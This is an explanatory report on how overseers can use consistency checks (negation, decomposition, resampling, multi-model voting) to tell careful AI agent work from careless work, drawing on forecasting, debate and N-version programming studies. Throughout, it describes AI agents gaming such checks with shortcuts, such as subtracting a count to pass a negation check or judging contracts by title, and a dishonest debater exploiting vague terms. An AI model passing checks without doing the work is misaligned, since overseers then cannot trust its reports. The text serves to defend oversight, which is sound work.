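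With 60% on both sides, the bettor's best move is to bring both probabilities to 50%. If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.182 on the question of whether it will happen (log 0.5 − log 0.6) and gains 0.223 on the question of whether it won't (log 0.5 − log 0.4). The profit is 0.041. If the event doesn't happen, the loss and the gain change places and the profit is the same. For a probability a of the event and b of its negation, the general formula is

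V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

When a and b add up to 1, the expression inside the logarithm equals 1 and the profit is zero.

Forecasts vary a little from run to run, so the researchers count a check as failed only when the profit reaches 0.01. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give roughly that profit, and the 60–60 case gives about four times as much. An error of the same size gives a larger profit when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. For example, 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give a profit of 0.057, because one answer puts the chance of the event not happening at 11% and the other puts it at 1%.

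### Consistency and forecasting accuracy

Paleka and colleagues then tested whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The forecasters were eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and several were tested both with and without written reasoning. The questions concerned events after the models' training data ended. The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. GPT-4o wrote the logically related questions, and a model then screened out sets that didn't fit, such as those with a supposed negation that wasn't the true opposite.

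They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25 because including them would have made the link between consistency and accuracy look stronger.

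The table gives the correlation between the bettor's profit and the Brier score. A positive number means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The last column gives the result for an imaginary forecaster that answers 50% to every question.

| Check | What must hold | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
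| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| And | P(A and B) lies in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| Or | P(A or B) lies in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
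| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| Expected evidence | P(A) equals its average over B happening and not happening | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

Part of the combined correlation reflects general ability, since more capable models tend to be both more consistent and better at forecasting. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks together were therefore only slightly more informative than an exam that doesn't test forecasting. The conditional check was much more informative. But the study covered at most 14 combinations of model and prompt,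 and Paleka and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for future models.

They also point out that a forecaster could pass several checks by answering 50% to everything. By the rules in the table, it would pass seven of the ten. It would fail the conditional check, for example, because its answers imply a 25% chance of both events happening (half of 50%), but it gives 50%. On the news questions, the three checks it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy. On the website questions, two of those three again had the highest correlations. This pattern would be expected if a check is a poor guide to accuracy when a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything about the events. The evidence is thin, though, and the researchers' alternative measure, based on statistical tests, separated the checks less clearly.

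The correlations compare forecasters, not individual forecasts, so they can help an overseer choose between two models but not decide whether a particular coherent forecast is right. They are also weak evidence of how carefully the models worked, because the models answered without looking anything up.

Paleka and colleagues next tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it consistent. Their program took each question, generated a related one, and put both to GPT-4o-mini. It then replaced the model's answers with the probabilities to which the bettor would have moved them, without retraining the model. For instance, if the model gave 60% to both a question and its negation, the program changed each answer to 50%. The program could repeat this on its own corrected forecasts up to four times.

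On the news questions, four rounds of correction for negation cut the share of failed negation checks from 43% to 9%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, and the average profit from violations of the conditional check rose from 0.062 to 0.131. Correcting for paraphrases improved the Brier score to 0.175, and correcting for expected evidence improved it to 0.173, but correcting for negation and paraphrases together worsened it to 0.202. The researchers found no reliable gain in accuracy, or in consistency on checks that the program had not corrected for. Changing the probabilities of an event and its negation from 60% each to 50% each removes the contradiction but adds no information about the event.

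### Asking about the whole and about the parts

In a decomposition check on the contracts, one run receives the full folder and lists the files that contain a renewal clause. Software then starts 80 more runs, each of which checks a single contract for the clause. An ordinary program collects the 80 answers into a second list and compares it with the first.

Suppose the agent reports that 23 contracts contain the clause. The overseer asks how many do not, and the agent answers 57. The two numbers add up to 80, so the negation check passes. But the separate runs find the clause in 31 contracts.

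The negation check missed the problem because the agent could get 57 by subtracting 23 from 80, without opening any files. If the overseer had asked the second question in a new run that didn't include the first answer, the agent couldn't have subtracted, but another shortcut might have worked just as well. An agent that searches for "renew" and finds 23 matches will find the same 23 in the new run and report that the other 57 have no clause.

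Passing a consistency check is therefore evidence of care only if a shortcut would take about as much effort as doing the work. If the shortcut is much easier, a careless agent can pass as easily as a careful one. A failure is informative even when the check is easy, since an agent that reports 23 contracts with the clause and 60 without it has certainly made a mistake.

Fluri and colleagues showed that a simple instruction can help a model pass negation checks without making its forecasts more coherent in other respects. They told GPT-4 to begin each answer by writing out the opposite question and then to answer both together, which gave it a way to make the two numbers add up. Serious violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Violations of Bayes' rule also rose, from 58.8% to 68.6%, though the researchers did not consider that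 change significant.

In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. Contradictions were far rarer than in the forecasts. The researchers think this may be because each case contained only a few facts, so the model could apply simple rules. Such rules produce consistent decisions whether or not the decisions are legally correct.

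Giving each contract to a separate run makes most shortcuts less attractive, because an agent saves little by skipping one short file, whereas it saves most of its work by reading only 11 files out of 80. But separate runs that each search for "renew" will still miss the same clauses as a search of the whole folder.

The overseer can make that shortcut fail by asking for details that an agent has to find in the text. For example, it might ask the run with the full folder for the notice period in every renewing contract, and ask each single-contract run for the notice period in its own file. If the agent with the full folder assumed that every contract followed one template, its answers would match the single-contract answers only where the template holds. Total fees are even harder to guess. An agent that read 11 contracts and scaled up could produce a plausible total, but that total would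 be very unlikely to equal the sum of 80 separately reported fees.

When the two lists disagree, the overseer should compare them file by file. If the original list has 23 contracts and the new one has 31, at least eight are in dispute. If the lists share only 20 contracts, then 3 appear only on the original list and 11 only on the new one, so 14 are in dispute. A person can settle the disagreement by reading those 14 instead of all 80.

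The main drawback is that 80 extra runs may cost more than the original one, but checking a random sample of the parts is often enough to expose a careless answer. If the original list wrongly omits eight contracts and the overseer separately checks a random 20 of the 80, the sample has about a 91% chance of including at least one of the eight.

### Keeping the runs separate

As in a resampling check, the runs must not see one another's answers. Research on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, illustrates why. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a person who couldn't work out the answer alone judges between them. When researchers tried this with human debaters, they found that a dishonest debater could use a vague term and later choose its meaning to defend whichever part of the argument was attacked.

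For example, a debater might claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, although there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater splits the claim into three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. When challenged, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5 for the lower range, or 5 and 7 for the upper range. Each count is defensible on its own, but both include 5.

The researchers addressed this with cross-examination. The opponent may question a separate copy of the debater that has no access to the later part of the argument, and may quote its reply to the judge. Here the opponent would ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, the upper range contains only one prime. If it answers yes, the ranges overlap and the counts can't simply be added. The copy has no information about which part is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the debater's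 case.

Separate copies can still agree for poor reasons, because they are the same model. If both copies answer "yes" to every question, their answers will always match. An overseer can counter this by asking some runs whether a contract contains the clause and others whether it lacks it, in random order, so that a fixed reply produces contradictions.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, directly measured the effect of answering subquestions in isolation. They tested an early Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In one method, the model reasoned step by step before answering. In another, it broke the question into subquestions and answered them all in one conversation. In a third, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in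 a new conversation that did not contain the original question. For example, to find out whether one band formed before another, the model would ask separately when each band formed and then compare the two dates.

The researchers also repeated the test with a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Separately, they planted mistakes in the model's reasoning to see whether the final answer changed.

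| Method | Accuracy | Loss of accuracy after a wrong suggestion | Final answers that changed after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one conversation | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate conversations | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

Answering the subquestions without seeing the wrong suggestion protected the model only partly, perhaps because it saw the original question again when it combined the answers. Splitting the question within one conversation gave no protection, and the model did worse than with ordinary reasoning. Isolating the subquestions made little difference to a subtler bias, in which the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. None of the three methods lost more than three points of accuracy with this bias.

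The tests with planted mistakes, however, showed that the model's final answer depended much more on its written reasoning when that reasoning consisted of subquestions, even within a single conversation. This matters to an overseer checking the steps, because steps the model ignores don't show how it reached its answer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used decomposition to produce answers, not to check them against an answer to the unsplit question. But their result suggests that if the single-contract runs are given the report of 23, their answers may lean towards it, as the model's answers leaned towards the user's suggestion. The overseer should therefore keep the report, and any hint of the expected number, out of those runs. The experiment tested one model that is now several generations old, and newer models may be more or less easily swayed.

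### Errors that come from the splitting

Factored decomposition lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with step-by-step reasoning, and some failures came from splitting the question. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the original context, and occasionally repeated it instead of rewording it. In other cases, the answers to the subquestions supported more than one option.

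Contracts can lose context in the same way. An amendment in another file may cancel contract 37's renewal clause, or a framework agreement may set the length of the contract's term. A run that receives contract 37 alone will misjudge it, however carefully it reads, while a run with the whole folder could get it right. The overseer can reduce this problem by grouping each contract with its amendments before splitting the folder.

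Separate runs may also apply different standards. One may count "continues from year to year" as automatic renewal and another may not, whereas a single run is more likely to use one reading for all 80 files. Every run should therefore receive the same written definition of the clause, with doubtful cases decided in advance. The boundaries between batches should be defined just as clearly. If one batch covers contracts signed from 2020 to 2022 and the next covers 2022 to 2024, contracts from 2022 will be counted twice.

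Small error rates add up when there are many parts. Suppose 25 contracts contain the clause, and the single-contract runs find all of them but also wrongly report the clause in one in ten of the other 55. That adds about 5.5 false reports, for a total of 30 or 31. The original answer of 23 would then be closer to the truth than the 31 that seemed to refute it. The overseer can't assume that the answers about the parts are correct, which is another reason to read the disputed contracts.

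An error can also be spread too thinly to notice. If the agent overstates total annual fees by €40,000, the error is only €500 per contract, and an overseer who tolerates differences of that size in each part will find nothing wrong. Debate researchers met a harder version of this problem, in which a dishonest debater spreads an error through an argument so long that neither side can locate it. They have since worked on a form of debate meant to avoid this, which relies on small changes in the parts not having a large effect on the overall answer. For fees, the overseer can simply add up the separately reported amounts and check that the sum matches the agent's total exactly.

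Finally, the check can miss omissions if the agent decides what the parts are. If the agent lists the contracts and leaves out a subfolder, its answers about the whole and about the parts will omit the same files and still agree. Having an ordinary program list every file in the folder removes that risk with very little effort.

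## The argument from consistency to care

An overseer who treats agreement between runs as a sign of careful work relies on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Careful runs tend to agree.
2. Careless runs tend to disagree.
3. The runs do not share a cause, other than the evidence itself, that would give them the same answer.
4. So agreement is evidence that the runs were careful.

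The exception for the evidence is necessary because careful runs share the evidence as a common cause. Five agents that read the same 80 contracts report the same 24 renewal clauses because those clauses are in the files. The argument is weaker when something else, such as a misleading file name, could have produced the same agreement.

All three premises have exceptions, so agreement can only change the probability that the work was done carefully. The size of that change depends on how often careful and careless work each lead to agreement.

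### How far agreement should move an estimate

Suppose an agent does 70% of its jobs carefully, and the overseer runs each job several times. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the runs of one job are either all careful or all careless. The runs agree in 90% of the careful jobs and 60% of the careless ones. Out of 100 jobs, the overseer would then see:

| | Runs agree | Runs disagree | Total |
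|---|---|---|---|
| Careful jobs | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Careless jobs | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| All jobs | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The runs agree in 81 jobs, 63 of which were done carefully, so agreement raises the probability of care from 70% to about 78%. They disagree in the other 19, 7 of which were done carefully, so disagreement lowers the probability from 70% to about 37%.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of an observation if the work was careful, divided by its probability if the work was careless. For agreement the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so agreement multiplies the initial 70-to-30 odds of care by 1.5. For disagreement it is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which divides the initial odds by four. This overseer therefore learns more from a failed check than from a passed one.

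If the runs also agreed in 90% of the careless jobs, 27 of those jobs would pass along with the 63 careful ones. Careful jobs would then make up 70% of the 90 that passed, the same as the overseer's starting estimate, so agreement would give no evidence of care. Yet the runs would agree more often than before, in 90 jobs out of 100 instead of 81. A high agreement rate therefore does not show that the check can tell careful work from careless work.

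A second passed check with the same likelihood ratio would raise the estimate from 78% to 84%, but only if work that passes the first check can still fail the second. If a careless agent passed the first check with a shortcut that also passes the second, the second adds no evidence.

The 90% and 60% are invented. Getting real figures would require comparing work known to be careful with work known to be careless, as researchers have done with survey respondents. Those figures may change once anyone starts rewarding consistency.

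### When careful runs differ

Careful runs may disagree because the task has no single right answer. If the overseer asks which contracts the company should renegotiate first, one run may rank them by annual fee and another by notice period, even though both read every page. If careful runs agreed only 60% of the time, as often as careless ones, the check would again be worthless.

Some questions seem to have one answer but can be read in several ways. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and on some they split almost evenly. Kohli cites earlier research that found such disagreement to be systematic rather than random.

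Two programs can both calculate correctly and still appear to disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) compared programs that different people had written to the same specification. In an earlier experiment elsewhere, programs that did the same calculation in a different order had produced tiny differences that looked like failures, so Knight and Leveson gave every programmer the same function for comparing decimal numbers. They also rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that the earlier experiment had exposed.

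For the contracts, the overseer should compare the runs only on questions that the written definition of automatic renewal settles. Differences in their advice on what to renegotiate should not count against them.

When only one answer can be right, disagreement between runs proves that something went wrong but, as with logical checks, does not show where. If one run reports 24 renewal clauses and another reports 26, both may be wrong, since the true number could be 25. The error may even be in the program that compared the answers. The run that disagrees with the rest may be the careful one, for example if it read the amendments and the other four ignored them. A careful run can also misjudge a phrase, which is one reason disagreement lowers the estimate to 37% rather than to zero.

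Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found many contradictions of this kind in puzzles where one agent makes the plan and another carries it out. Both agents reported what they saw in a fixed format, and a program compared their reports on the same scene. The program could detect contradictions without an answer key, because a box can't be in two columns at once. The two agents contradicted each other at least once in 85% of the failed runs. The comparison could not show which agent had misread the scene, but when the researchers showed the agents their contradictions and let them discuss the disputed facts, two versions of GPT-5.6 raised their success rate on one set of puzzles from 38.6% to 54.4%.

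### When careless runs agree

An agent that takes the same shortcut every time will give perfectly consistent answers. Suppose an agent has to list the contracts that renew automatically, and it judges each one by its title, assuming that every "subscription agreement" renews and no "purchase order" does. It will return the same list in all ten runs without opening a file. Mehta's agents consistently got some tasks wrong, which shows that repeated answers can be wrong, whatever the cause.

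Whether careless runs agree depends on how concentrated their answers are. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of careless runs that give each answer, two independent careless runs will match with probability

q₁² + q₂² + …

Two runs that guess evenly among ten answers match 10% of the time. If nine in ten runs give the same wrong answer, two runs match at least 81% of the time. Wrong answers are often concentrated like this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested many models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

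Other careless runs stop reading at different points or guess differently each time. The 60% in the example could come from a mixture of jobs that use a fixed shortcut and jobs that vary in this way. Suppose 10 of the 30 careless jobs use a fixed shortcut and always agree, while the other 20 agree 40% of the time. Then 10 + 8 = 18 careless jobs pass the check, as in the table, and more than half of them used the fixed shortcut.

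Extra runs would catch most of the other eight but none of those ten. Even if careful jobs kept agreeing 90% of the time, agreement could raise the probability of care to at most 63/73, or about 86%. To do better, the overseer has to make the shortcut give different answers, for example by changing the titles of some files between runs.

### When runs share a cause

Copies of one model have the same training, and an overseer usually gives them the same prompt and sources. Any of these can cause a shared error. The training may have taught the model that software subscriptions nearly always renew. A prompt that mentions "renewal clauses" may lead every run to search for that phrase. The folder may contain an old spreadsheet listing the contracts with renewal clauses, and every run may copy it.

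Mouzouni's discount for correlated runs, by which ten runs counted as fewer than three, comes from a standard calculation of the effective number of independent runs. Suppose each of n runs has a probability p of making an error, and the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ. The correlation is 0 if an error in one run makes an error in the other no more likely, and 1 if they always err together. If the runs are independent, the share of them that err has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Correlation increases the variance because every pair of runs now tends to err together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds up the contributions of all the pairs and obtains

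variance = p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The effective number of runs is the number of independent runs that would have the same variance, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). If the correlation ρ is 0.5, ten runs count as about 1.8 independent runs and a hundred count as about 1.98. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2, however many runs the overseer adds.

Majority voting has a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the lowest error rate a majority vote can reach under a simple model, in which each voter has a hidden score that determines whether it errs, and these scores are correlated. In this model, if every voter is right 80% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the majority will be wrong about 12% of the time even with an unlimited number of voters.

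The effective number describes how precisely an average can be known, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that even this interpretation is exact only when every member's errors have the same variance. The number does not give the chance that a unanimous answer is right.

An overseer who wants to use agreement as evidence of care also needs to know how strongly the careless runs are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines models that repeatedly judge whether an answer is correct, and calculates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers. Without that separation, an accurate model's judgements would appear highly correlated simply because it keeps accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Likewise, agreement among careful runs that read the same contracts is no cause for worry.

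### Programs written by separate people and agents

If copies of one model make the same mistakes, an obvious remedy is to give the task to different workers. Engineers tried this long before language models, in a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the programs run on the same input, and a vote decides the output. In theory, a wrong majority is very unlikely if the programs fail independently.

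Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

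Six of the programs never failed, and the others gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. The published statistics imply that this would have happened only about 126 times if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so being taught in the same classroom could not explain the shared failures.

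About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one case, programmers testing whether three points lay on a straight line checked for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Two programs with this fault failed 231 times and 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

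They warned that their result came from one small program and did not mean that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused critics of misstating what they had done, and pointed out that they had examined only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent.

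Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combining five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

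Most of the faulty programs took the same geometric shortcut. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far too large. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity in the specification, where two ways of measuring an angle are equivalent in theory but give different results when a program rounds the numbers.

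Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the benefit seems to have come mainly from outvoting mistakes that few programs shared. One very poor program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and two sound partners could outvote it. Voting could not correct a shortcut that two of the three programs shared. The groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, close to the 419 inputs on which programs in every language failed together.

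*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares the improvement in reliability from voting among programs with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 competition problems in five languages. Votes among three programs achieved 44% of the expected improvement when the programs came from different models, and 27% when they all came from one. Changing the style of the prompt, for instance by asking for an unconventional solution, had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. The expected improvement was estimated by assuming that all tests of a problem are equally hard, so some of the shortfall may reflect difficult tests rather than shared habits.

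### Different language models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the recent comparisons, covering more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both answered a four-option question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

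Comparing models with random choice exaggerates how similar they are, because some wrong options tempt almost everybody. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still tended to share more errors than chance would explain.

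To predict which pairs would share fewer errors, they also gave the models open-ended questions and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together, as in a zip file, after allowing for how often each character appeared. Text compresses better when it repeats patterns. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 is the maximum, the score for shared errors was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least). An overseer could use the compression test to choose a second model, though the link was modest and even the pairs with the least similar patterns shared more errors than expected by chance.

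Newer models' errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56. The errors of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models from the same company.

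Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families did little better on the questions about pairs of sentences. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, if each is right more than half the time and they vote independently. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%), whereas Kohli's simulation of independent voters predicted about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if they had been independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, even where many of them disagreed.

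Researchers can estimate the effective number of independent models from the spread of their votes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on each software package. The number of positive votes had a variance of 1.17, about 3.1 times the 0.38 expected from independent models, so the five models counted as about 1.6 independent ones (5/3.1).

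| Study | Voters | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Mixing strong and weak models increased independence most. The six frontier models counted as only 1.9 independent models, and adding the five small ones doubled that figure. But the small models were right only 66% of the time. On the same questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). Weak models have another drawback for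 an overseer who is looking for disagreement, because they will often disagree with a careful answer only because they are wrong.

Using several models therefore helps, but far less than one would expect from the number of models. In the study of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5% correctly, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them. Because all these studies measure shared errors rather than shared carelessness, they show that agreement between models from different companies may have a common cause, but not how often that cause is a shortcut.

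### Witnesses and suspicious agreement

Similarly, agreement among witnesses supports a story only if, among other conditions, each report is some evidence by itself. Suppose each of five witnesses independently has a one-in-six chance of picking out the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty. The probability that all five pick out the suspect is then (1/6)⁵ in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement is no evidence of guilt.

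The reports must also have separate origins. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, compares one piece of evidence that multiplies the odds of guilt by ten billion with ten independent pieces that each multiply them by ten. Both are equally strong in theory, but a slight doubt about whether evidence is genuine removes most of the value of the single piece and little of the value of the ten. In another example, an observation that would multiply the odds by about 13 multiplies them by less than four when the only source is a witness who lies one time in six. If one person invented all ten weak pieces, they would be as fragile as the strong one, and the same is true of ten runs that copied the same spreadsheet.

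An overseer also has a slightly different aim from a court's, which is to learn whether the witnesses looked rather than whether their story is true. Matching details help with this if they would have been hard to guess. If the outputs of two separate runs both give 47 days as the notice period in contract 37, the figure probably came from the contract or from another source that both runs used.

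Agreement among results can even be evidence that they are unreliable. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a Roman pot found in Britain. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive 70% of the time if the pot is British and 30% of the time if it is Italian. But 1% of pots are contaminated because the maker added the element to the clay, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The first five positive results make a British origin more likely, but further ones make it less likely, and the probability eventually falls back to 50%. An uncontaminated British pot should sometimes test negative, so a long run of positive results suggests that the pot is contaminated, in which case the test cannot distinguish a British pot from an Italian one.

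Gunn and colleagues apply the same calculation to police line-ups. In experiments, witnesses picked out a guilty person about half the time. In a biased line-up, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, they assume that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. They also assume that the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If only one in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. They connect this result with a rule in the Talmud that acquitted a defendant whom every judge had found guilty.

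A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, objects that the paper contains no data from real line-ups and that its conclusion probably depends on its model's assumptions. One reader disputes the interpretation of the Talmud, and another points out that witnesses can agree on the wrong person without any misconduct, for instance because all they noticed was blond hair. The post's objection is fair about the exact numbers, since the researchers chose the rate of bias and treated line-ups as either fair or heavily biased. It doesn't affect the underlying reasoning, which requires only that unanimity be more likely when something has gone wrong than when it hasn't.

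That can happen with the contracts. Suppose ten of the 80 are doubtful, and a careful run reaches the usual answer on each of them 90% of the time. Five careful runs will agree on all ten in only about one job in 200, whereas five runs that judge contracts by their titles will always agree. If 70 of every 100 jobs use careful runs and 10 use runs that judge by title, nearly all the perfect matches will come from those 10.

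The calculation assumes that careful runs vary independently on each doubtful contract, but copies of one model may resolve all of them the same way. An overseer can check this using earlier jobs whose logs show careful reading. If those runs differed on doubtful contracts and the new ones don't, the overseer should read the new logs before accepting the list.

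## Tests in which care was varied on purpose

Psychologists have measured careless answering because it spoils questionnaire data. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) cites estimates that 8–12% of respondents in a typical study answer without properly reading the questions. An experimenter can find out which signs identify these respondents by asking some people to answer carefully and others carelessly, then testing whether a measure of consistency separates the two groups.

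### Measuring consistency within a questionnaire

A personality questionnaire includes several differently worded questions on the same topic, so researchers can compare a person's answers with each other. Psychometric synonyms are pairs of questions that people tend to answer alike, such as "I talk a lot" and "I enjoy long conversations". Researchers usually find these pairs in the data, for instance by taking every pair whose answers correlate above 0.60 across all respondents. For each person, they then calculate the correlation between the answers to the first question of every pair and the answers to the second.

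Suppose someone answers five pairs of questions on a six-point scale, rating the first question in each pair 5, 2, 6, 3 and 4, and the second 6, 2, 5, 3 and 4. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.9, which suggests the person read the questions. If the second set were 2, 5, 6, 4 and 3, the correlation would be zero. One mismatched pair is only weak evidence of carelessness, since a person can talk a lot and still dislike long conversations.

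Psychometric antonyms are pairs that people tend to answer in opposite ways, such as "I talk a lot" and "I am usually quiet", so a careful person's correlation across these pairs should be strongly negative. To measure even–odd consistency, the researcher splits each scale, a group of questions about one trait, into its even- and odd-numbered questions, scores each half, and correlates the two sets of scores across the scales. Synonyms work much like a paraphrase check and antonyms like a check on negation, except that the relations are only tendencies.

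The area under the curve (AUC) shows how well a measure distinguishes careless sets of answers from careful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mehta used the same statistic to score signs of failure in AI agents.

### People instructed to be careless

Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, tested 14 such measures in several experiments. For Study 4, they recruited 481 people through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. Everyone first answered 60 questions about their own personality as honestly as possible. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups and had them answer the same questions again. They again asked two groups to be careful, one of them for a £1 bonus. They told a third group, of 118 people, to answer the last third of the questions without effort, and a fourth, of 122, to answer all the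 questions without effort. They promised that nobody would lose any pay.

The questions also included eight bogus items, which are statements that almost nobody can truthfully agree with, such as "I have never used a computer", which two of the other experiments used. Bogus items test attention directly because the researcher knows the right answer.

Synonym consistency identified careless people almost as well as bogus items, which are questions with known answers. When people were careless throughout, consistency had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.98 for the bogus items. When they were careless only in the last third, the AUCs fell to 0.85 for consistency and 0.89 for the bogus items.

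Studies 1 and 2 used Swiss conscripts, who watched a five-minute video of an actor and rated his personality. Study 3 produced no usable results because people didn't follow the instructions well enough. Study 5 repeated Study 4 with different people and replaced the bogus items with items that told people to choose a particular answer. Each cell below gives the AUC for partly careless answers, then for fully careless ones.

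| Measure | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 4 | Study 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
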